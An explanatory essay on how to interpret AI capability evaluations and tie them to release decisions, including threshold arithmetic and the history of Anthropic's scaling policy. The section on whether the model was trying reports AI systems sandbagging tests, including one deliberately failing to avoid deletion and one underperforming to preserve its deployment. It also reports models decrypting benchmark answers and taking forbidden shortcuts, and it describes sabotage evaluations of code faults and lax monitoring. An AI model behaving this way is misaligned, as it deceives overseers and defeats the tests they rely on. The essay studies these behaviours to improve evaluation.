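A single additional success can change whether the rule finds a plateau. The hacking suite had 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts. One success in the second half of the budget raises the score by 0.28 points, which gives g = 0.94 and counts as a plateau. Two successes give g = 1.87, which counts as continued growth. A plateau also applies only to the set-up tested, because a better scaffold might make the curve rise again.

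In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described another guide, cost per success, which the security company Irregular proposed. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the token budget grows, cost per success usually falls at first, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which it is lowest.

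That budget is a good estimate of what a thrifty attacker would spend, but it can be too small to show what a model can do. Suppose 100 attempts at a small budget cost $300 and produce 10 successes, or $30 per success. At a larger budget, 100 attempts cost $1,000 and produce 25 successes, or $40 per success. An evaluator who uses the smaller budget would report a success rate of 10 per cent, although an attacker willing to pay $10 more per success could reach 25 per cent.

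Large token budgets are often affordable. AISI's attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, the specimen test's 200 attempts would cost about $2,000, a small sum for a company deciding whether to delay a release. Longer tasks cost more, and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

Evaluators can instead save money by running fewer attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that stops repeating a task once the interval around the estimated success rate is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 per cent without affecting the scores, though the saving depends on how many runs the evaluators had planned.

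These rules are safer than stopping when the score looks good, but in tests of dangerous abilities they can miss a rare success. Intervals are narrow near zero, so a string of early failures can end the test just before the model succeeds. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent.

### Was the model trying?

A low score does not show that a model lacks an ability if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test, however large the testing budget. Sandbagging can look exactly like inability. If the model that scored 20 per cent deliberately failed half of the attempts it could have won, its real success rate is 40 per cent, which is high enough under the specimen plan to bring in outside experts.

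Researchers have seen models deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the o3 model took a chemistry test and found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set. The note gave o3 an obvious reason to fail, so the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do so in ordinary tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research later saw Meta's Muse Spark underperform to preserve its deployment. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and described the scenarios as classic traps.

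A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only on them. O'Brien reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Evaluators who look for this awareness only in what a model writes will therefore miss most of it.

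Awareness of being tested can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. That would make the model look better at searching than it is.

A model that is trying hard can also score low because it misunderstands the purpose of a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests checked how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for those that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference.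 Telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, while telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. A poor result on a safety test may therefore come from a misunderstanding as well as from a bad tendency.

### What developers measure

The system cards that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks now also cover its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For its biology tests, Anthropic ran several versions of the model from different points in training, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score for each test. That score is probably somewhat too high, as with the best of ten set-ups, but for a dangerous ability this errs on the side of caution. Reporting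 the highest score protects against refusals and one badly performing version, but not against sandbagging by every version.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, reports how often the model's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of being tested. Anthropic ran automated audits, in which software puts the model in many situations and looks for bad behaviour. An investigator then used tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

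cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures leave out what readers most need to know. They don't reveal whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair. If awareness affected only the wording of an answer, Anthropic's conclusions about the model could stand, but if it turned bad behaviour into good, the audits would make the model look safer than it is. Nor is 43 per cent the share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test, since a lower score can mean that awareness was present but had no visible connection to its choices. And because the audits look at behaviour, the figure is not an estimate of sandbagging on tests of ability.

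A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment and one added sentence, but it measures the direction and size of an effect that Anthropic's figures leave unclear.

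### Remedies and the evidence for them

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes having a new model continue real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. This is a promising way to study common behaviour, but it is less useful for dangerous abilities because few ordinary conversations call for them. It is also difficult to check that a test is realistic because, as *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out, every measure of realism has to be validated with data from real use.

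Researchers can examine a model's internal signals to detect that it is aware of being tested, even when it doesn't say so, and can suppress the signals they find. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, in which suppressing one signal that distinguishes tests from conversations moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other signals or random ones had much less effect. This is direct evidence that awareness of being tested had made the model look better behaved. But researchers can suppress only the signals they have identified, and they need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

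Comparing a test's results with real use is the best-supported way to check the test, because real use is what the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies in roughly 100,000 older public conversations, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with its best estimates from recent use. As with surrogate endpoints, such comparisons work only for harms common enough to count, and they come too late for a decision about a model that nobody has used yet.

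A fourth proposal is to keep details of evaluations out of training data. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) argues that this is technically feasible but acknowledges that the case for it rests mainly on intuition and conceptual arguments. All such methods may make evaluation awareness harder to see without making it less common, a danger Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025).

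### Can tests of outputs ever establish safety?

Most evaluations look only at a model's outputs. One argument holds that such tests can never establish safety by themselves. For any finite set of test results, a program could give exactly those outputs on the test questions and behave in any way elsewhere. It might recognise the test questions and send them to a harmless component, while a dangerous component handles everything else. Evaluators who see only the outputs can't distinguish this program from a safe one.

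The same reasoning applies to high scores. A program that looks up stored answers to the test questions would pass the test but have no ability beyond it. Nobody thinks current models work in either way, but that judgment rests on knowledge of how developers build them, not on the test results.

The argument is logically correct, but it applies to all reasoning from samples. A drug trial can't prove that the drug will work on the next patient unless we assume that this patient resembles those in the trial. Tests can still support a conclusion when combined with stated assumptions, which other people can then examine.

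In the earlier example, 300 independent trials without misbehaviour put the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate at about 1 per cent. That bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If it instead recognises 80 per cent of tests, always behaves well in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, only a fifth of the trials are informative and the bound rises to about 5 per cent. If it recognises every test, the trials set no bound. The same results therefore support different conclusions, depending on how often the model is assumed to recognise a test.

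A comment on *A framework for eval awareness* objects to this reply. If evaluators could trust a model not to behave strategically, they would hardly need to test it, so a test that assumes such trust is useless for detecting strategic behaviour. The objection is right when evaluators have no separate evidence for the assumption. An assumption is more useful when they do have such evidence and when it concerns something else, such as whether the model can hide its behaviour.

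Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised as a series of numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act unnoticed. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model almost never succeeded in tests of acting undetected. But this is also a low score, and a model with something to hide would have a reason to fail these tests too. The claim that Sonnet 5 can't act undetected therefore needs support from evidence that the model can't easily control, such as readings of its internal activity, the content of its training data and the abilities of weaker models trained in similar ways.

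## How should a result be tied to a decision?

Even after running the best test it can, a company may be unsure whether its model is dangerous, and it still has to decide what to do. Under the specimen plan for the hacking test, the company delays the release if the model's score reaches 50 per cent, but the plan gives no reason for choosing 50 instead of 30 or 70. The right threshold depends on how much harm people will accept, how the score relates to that harm, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

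### From acceptable harm to a trigger score

A risk threshold is the level of expected harm, or the probability of harm, above which a risk is unacceptable. A capability threshold is an ability, such as breaking into company networks without human help, that calls for stronger safeguards. A trigger score is a test score, chosen in advance, that sets off a stated action. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses the term "indicative thresholds" for such scores.

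Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies should start from a risk threshold because it directly sets how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold could limit how far a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold alone does not explain why one level of ability is too dangerous and a slightly lower level is not. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

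Aviation regulators can apply risk thresholds more directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flight (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). Aircraft engineers have long records of how often parts fail, but AI companies have no such records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

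To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which breaks the harm into quantities that people can estimate separately. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose 5,000 criminal groups each attack four companies a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The annual damage is 20,000 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $1 billion. If the risk threshold is an extra $1 billion a year, the AI model must not raise the attackers' success rate above 10 per cent.

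Experts then judge how capable a model would have to be to raise it that far, which is the capability threshold. Suppose they conclude that the model would have to break into a typical company network by itself in half of its attempts. If the 40 tasks in the hacking test are a fair sample of such networks, the danger level on the test is a success rate of 50 per cent.

The experts' judgement is the weakest step. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then run simulations that draw from those ranges to estimate the distribution of total damage. In an earlier pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to estimate the chance of success at steps in an attack. This approach makes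 the link between score and harm explicit, so others can correct it. But there is very little data on real harm to check it against, and the experts who forecast the results of the biology trial greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices.

Crossing a capability threshold doesn't necessarily rule out a release. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers usually apply a second threshold to the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Some compare that risk with a fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in 2023, and others compare it with the tools and models already available. Comparing with what is already available can lead to "risk creep". If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, every release looks acceptable by itself, but together they raise the risk by 63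 per cent. A fixed baseline prevents this, though a company that keeps to one may lose customers to less careful rivals.

### When to act

Suppose that p is the probability that a model is above the danger level. If the company delays the release to add safeguards and the model is safe, it pays the cost of a false alarm. If it releases the model without them and the model is dangerous, society pays the cost of a miss. The expected cost of adding safeguards is (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and the expected cost of going without them is p × C_miss. Assuming that the safeguards work, adding them is cheaper when

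p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

Suppose an unnecessary delay costs $10 million, and a dangerous model would do $990 million of damage before the company noticed and fixed the problem. A miss then costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, so the company should delay whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 per cent.

Before testing, the company puts that probability at 5 per cent, based on earlier models and forecasts. This prior is above 1 per cent, so without a test the company should add safeguards. It runs the test to find out whether it can safely leave them off.

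Suppose the test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Of the 865 models that the test clears, 10 are dangerous, or 1.2 per cent. That is still above 1 per cent, so the company should add safeguards even if its model passes. Of the 135 models that the test flags, 40 are dangerous, or 30 per cent, so the company should also add safeguards if its model is flagged. The test is useless for this decision because both results lead to the same action.

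A test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models would clear only 5 of them, along with the same 855 safe ones. A model that passed would have a 0.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the company could release it without the extra safeguards. The test would need to catch about 83 per cent of dangerous models to break even.

The same figures show how much a test is worth. Without a test, adding safeguards to every model costs an average of $9.5 million per model in unnecessary delays. With the better test, false alarms and misses cost an average of $5.9 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $3.6 million to run it. If it used the weaker test and released every model that passed, the average cost would be $10.9 million, more than adding safeguards to every model without testing.

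Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by a factor that depends on the test, and it justifies release only if that factor is at most

1 / (L × O)

where L is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and O is the prior odds of danger. In the example this is 1 / (99 × 5/95), or 0.19. A pass on the weaker test multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which is not quite low enough. A pass on the better test multiplies them by 0.11. A company can do this calculation before running a test, to check that a pass could justify a release.

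Tying a result to a decision requires knowing how often the test catches dangerous models. Kaur recommends running the test on a positive control, a reference model that is known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Even a good result on a positive control can mislead if the model under test is sandbagging, or deliberately failing. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models that try their best, but a quarter of dangerous models sandbag. The test then catches only 67.5 per cent of dangerous models, and the probability that a model is dangerous after passing rises from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent.

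### Leaving a safety margin

Companies test at intervals, and their models improve in between. If a company acts only when a test shows that a model has reached the danger level, the model may have reached it weeks earlier. The trigger therefore has to be lower than the danger level by at least as much as the ability could grow before the next test. For an ability that grows exponentially, the margin is

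2^(time between tests / doubling time)

Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests three months apart, so the threshold needs a margin of that size. If a model would be dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the company should act at about 22 hours.

A realistic margin would be wider. If the safeguards take another two months to build, the margin grows to 2^(5/3.6), or 2.6, and the trigger falls to about 15 hours. If attackers with better tools could also get a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the evaluators did, the trigger falls to about 10 hours. A wide margin leads to more false alarms, so a company may save money by testing more often. With monthly tests, the margin for growth between tests would be only 1.2.

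These factors apply to the time horizon, so the company can't simply divide a success rate by 1.8. For tasks of a single length, it can convert the factor using METR's logistic curve. With a slope of 0.6, a time horizon 1.8 times shorter corresponds to a drop of 0.5 in the log-odds of success. If the danger level is a success rate of 50 per cent, the trigger should therefore be about 38 per cent. The specimen plan brings in outside experts at 40 per cent, which is nearly early enough, but it delays the release only at 50 per cent.

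The formula also assumes steady growth. The doubling time of 3.6 months describes a trend across the leading models, and a single new model can jump well above it. The danger level may also change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that companies will revise their capability thresholds repeatedly, partly because society adapts to what AI can do. For example, if most businesses improve their network security, a given level of hacking skill will do less damage.

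### Showing danger and ruling it out

Suppose the model scores 45 per cent on the hacking test. With 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 11 points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 34 to 56 per cent. That range includes the danger level of 50 per cent, so the result doesn't establish whether the model is above it.

The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to show danger before demanding safeguards, it needs a score above about 61 per cent, so that the whole interval is above 50. If the company has to rule out danger before releasing the model, it needs a score below about 39. If the score falls in between, the decision goes against whoever has the burden of proof.

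The decision rule suggests who should bear the burden of proof. If the prior probability of danger is 5 per cent and the limit is 1 per cent, safeguards are the default and the company has to produce evidence that it can do without them. If the prior is only 0.5 per cent, release is the default unless someone produces evidence of danger. The weaker test could provide that evidence, because a flag would raise the probability to 3.9 per cent, which is above the limit. As models become more capable, the prior rises, and the burden of proof should move from the people who warn of danger to the developers.

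Ruling out danger usually takes much more evidence than showing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways used in industry to argue that a model is below a capability threshold. The one that takes the least work is to show that the model is consistently weaker than an earlier one already considered safe, but this argument fails if the earlier model was unsafe.

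If the new model is stronger, developers may test whether it can overcome a bottleneck, a step that experts think attackers must complete. For instance, a model that can't help novices with laboratory work might leave the main obstacle to a biological attack in place. The test works only if attackers can't avoid that step. The most direct and expensive method is to simulate a large part of the attack, as in the uplift trials, which doesn't require guessing which step is hardest.

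For rare harms, even a long run of clean results may not be enough. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and initially considers two harm rates equally likely, one twice the other. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer to settle on the lower one. If the higher rate is 0.01 per cent, the regulator needs about 92,000, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has only 2,100.

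A single harmful answer can be evidence that a model's harm rate is low. If a test of 520 prompts produces one harmful answer, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over a rate of 1 per cent, which would have produced about five. One verified success settles whether a model can ever do something, but not how often it does.

### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers who call a model safe on the basis of evaluations should have to publish and justify the assumptions behind that conclusion. Outside experts would then review the justifications.

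For a model that already exists, they list three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also be unable to cause the real harm, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Suppose the test catches every dangerous model when all three hold and none otherwise, and the assumptions are independent. If each has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the test catches 86 per cent of dangerous models, just enough to justify release in the worked example. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it catches 73 per cent, which isn't enough.

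Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts who understand how attackers work. They are much more doubtful about models that act on their own, which might find methods no human would think of. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can yet predict how much warning there will be, or show that there will be any. A safety margin calculated from a past trend could therefore fail unexpectedly.

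Barnett and Thiergart's most controversial proposal is that regulators should halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They believe that several of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so the proposal would stop some development even if every test found no danger. That follows from their view of the danger, because the decision rule also favours stopping if the prior probability of danger is high enough and missing it would do enough harm. People who reject that view can still accept the weaker proposal that developers publish their assumptions and have others review them. This takes little effort and lets outsiders see which assumption a safety claim depends on most.

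### Working back from a year of sabotage

A team at Anthropic tried to connect scores to danger levels for sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people using it. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about the project, Duvenaud (2024) explained that the team first considered setting a separate level for each skill. A model would count as dangerous if it had a certain hacking ability plus a certain ability to plan and manipulate people. Combining these levels became "a big mess", and the team felt it couldn't defend the results.

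The team then built four tests in which the model pursues a harmful goal in a more realistic setting. The model has to steer a person towards a bad decision, slip faults into a company's code, hide a dangerous ability or, when acting as a monitor, let bad behaviour through. In the first two tests, an overseer looks for anything suspicious, as a company might. In the decision test, people made worse decisions with the sabotaging models, but they were somewhat more suspicious of those models.

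To set thresholds, the team measured success and detection in single interactions, then simulated hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use. It worked backwards from the year's outcome to the scores that would be acceptable. A much simpler calculation shows the idea. Suppose a model can do serious damage only by getting ten faults into the code before anyone notices one. If reviewers catch each fault with probability d, independently, the model's chance of success is (1 − d)¹⁰. To keep that below 1 per cent, reviewers have to catch at least 37 per cent of the faults. If three faults were enough, reviewers would have to catch about 78 per cent.

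The trigger therefore depends heavily on how many faults a real attack would need, which the test can't measure. The calculation also assumes that the model's attempts are independent. Duvenaud mentioned the view that the hardest part of a large attack is waiting for the right moment, and a model that waited until its reviewers were careless would succeed more often than the formula predicts. He didn't think the new tests fully solved the problem, but they still improve on setting levels for separate skills, because people can criticise the simulated year and change its assumptions.

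### Objections to fixed thresholds

The decision rule relies on guesses about the prior and about how bad each kind of error would be, but a company that refuses to state these guesses still acts on them. If it releases a model that it thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, it is behaving as if a miss is at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Putting the numbers in writing lets other people dispute them.

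A rough guess may also be good enough. The table shows what the company should do after a pass on the better test, for several priors and cost ratios:

| Prior | Probability of danger after a pass | If a miss costs 9 times a false alarm | 99 times | 999 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | Release | Release | Add safeguards |
| 5% | 0.58% | Release | Release | Add safeguards |
| 20% | 2.7% | Release | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

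At a ratio of 99, everyone whose prior is below about 8 per cent should agree to release the model, so they don't need to settle whether the prior should be 1 per cent or 5. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to the allocation of donated kidneys and reports its results for seven such ratios chosen in advance. AI evaluators could also choose several ratios in advance and report their results for each.

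This reply is weaker for catastrophes, because people may disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much harm one would do, or refuse to express that harm in money at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and great uncertainty. It discusses robust decision making as one alternative, a method from climate planning that looks for options that work acceptably in many possible futures. When a miss would do great harm, both approaches may well favour safeguards. With a prior of 5 per cent and a ratio of 999, a test would have to catch about 98 per cent of dangerous models before a pass could justify going without safeguards, and few evaluators could show that their test does.

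A second worry is that a sharp threshold encourages companies to game the test. A company that wants to score just below the threshold can choose a weak scaffold, discard a few successes or train the model to fail. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Average agreement was 1.54 that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and 1.44 that companies may downplay risks to stay below them.

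But vague standards are even easier to get around, because a company can see a result and then decide it was never worrying. To get around a sharp threshold, the company has to manipulate the test itself, and prespecification and hidden tasks make that harder. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The experts in the survey agreed most strongly, with an average of 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Companies would also have less reason to cheat if the first trigger led only to more testing.

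Critics can also object that a single threshold wastes information. Scores of 49 and 51 per cent are practically the same when the margin of error is 11 points, but the specimen plan treats them differently. Some of this is unavoidable because the company has to decide whether to release the model, but it can have more than two options. Other industries often set one level above which a risk is unacceptable and another below which nobody needs to do more. In between, a company has to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The experts supported each part of this scheme, with averages between 0.90 and 1.25.

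Another option is to treat an unclear result as a reason to collect more data. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) tested this on computer models that predict the properties of materials. Acting on benchmark results alone led to wrong decisions for 20 per cent of candidate materials. Making a further measurement in every unclear case reduced the total cost, as long as one measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. The specimen plan similarly gives outside experts two weeks with any model that scores from 40 to 50 per cent. A further measurement can settle a question about a material, but the experts may still be unsure after their two weeks, so the plan should also state what happens in that case. The decision rule suggests keeping the safeguards unless the probability of danger has fallen below 1 per cent.

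Experienced people who consider all the evidence may make better decisions than a formula. They can notice that a sandbox was broken, or that a model solved the hardest tasks but failed the easy ones. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were neutral on average (0.00) about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. Koessler and colleagues likewise want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

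This is a good argument against following a risk estimate mechanically, but a weaker one against trigger scores. People who make an overall judgement a week before a launch know which answer their employer wants. Setting a trigger score in advance commits them to a standard before they know whether their model meets it. The company can still allow for judgement by letting its experts add safeguards to a model that scored below the trigger. If it wants to release a model that scored above the trigger without the promised safeguards, it should have to publish its reasons and the probability of danger it is assuming.

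## What happened when AI companies tied decisions to evaluation results?

Anthropic made the first public attempt to tie decisions to evaluation results in September 2023, when it released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked its models' abilities to the safeguards they would need. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times. Anthropic publishes the old versions and a log of the changes, so its policy is the best-documented case.

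### The original promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy used if-then commitments: if a model passed a stated level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third in detail, but left the fourth and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

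Anthropic also fixed some of its testing in advance, committing to test its models every three months, use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and the danger level. After a year, it reported where it had fallen short. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

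In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The company now had to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the danger level, rather than show that it passed set tests.

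This made the policy stricter in that a low score was no longer enough by itself, which is sensible because many things can produce a low score. But it also made the policy looser, because Anthropic could now choose the evidence after seeing it. Anthropic could have kept more of the old policy's discipline by fixing in advance how its staff would search for the best test, as the specimen plan does for prompts.

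### Safeguards for an unproven danger

The 2025 version of the policy also covered unclear results. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third safety level because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do this.

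The new safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced them at a reasonable cost and that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. The if-then commitment worked in this case, because the company had the burden of proof, couldn't meet it, and so added the safeguards.

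One of the episode's two weaknesses was that on 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard required at the third level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That may be right, but a company that changes a requirement just before it has to meet it can't expect outsiders to accept its reasons without evidence.

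The other weakness came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a news report on Webull, but acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere. A trigger can work as intended even when the safeguards it leads to have gaps, so evaluators need to test the safeguards as well as the model.

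### Version 3.0 and the "zone of ambiguity"

The threshold for AI research caused more trouble. In 2025, Anthropic promised extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It could easily rule this out by showing that the model couldn't handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That soon stopped working. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, has a time horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, in the middle of that range, on the suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

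In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

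Another reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. The last reason was that one company might not be able to reach the higher safety levels alone. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the fourth and fifth levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

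Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but says it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plans include a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

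Critics accuse Anthropic of dropping a binding promise when keeping it was about to become burdensome. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the point of if-then commitments was to agree on the response in advance. He now expects that if a leading lab's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

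The charge accurately describes the text, because the new policy drops the old requirement to have safeguards whatever competitors did. Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safeguards. These conditions are hard to verify, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

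Ambiguous test results are the weakest of the three reasons for the rewrite. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did in 2025. Ambiguity mainly weakens the case for others to do the same. The strongest reason is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful companies may take the lead. People can reasonably disagree about that, and model evaluations can't settle the disagreement.

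### Old and new thresholds

Anthropic kept adjusting the thresholds after the rewrite. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists two changes since the previous report, concerning the automation of AI research and the development of new chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | A model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. | The old wording could mean doubling researchers' productivity. It was also unclear what would follow if AI only offset a slowdown. |
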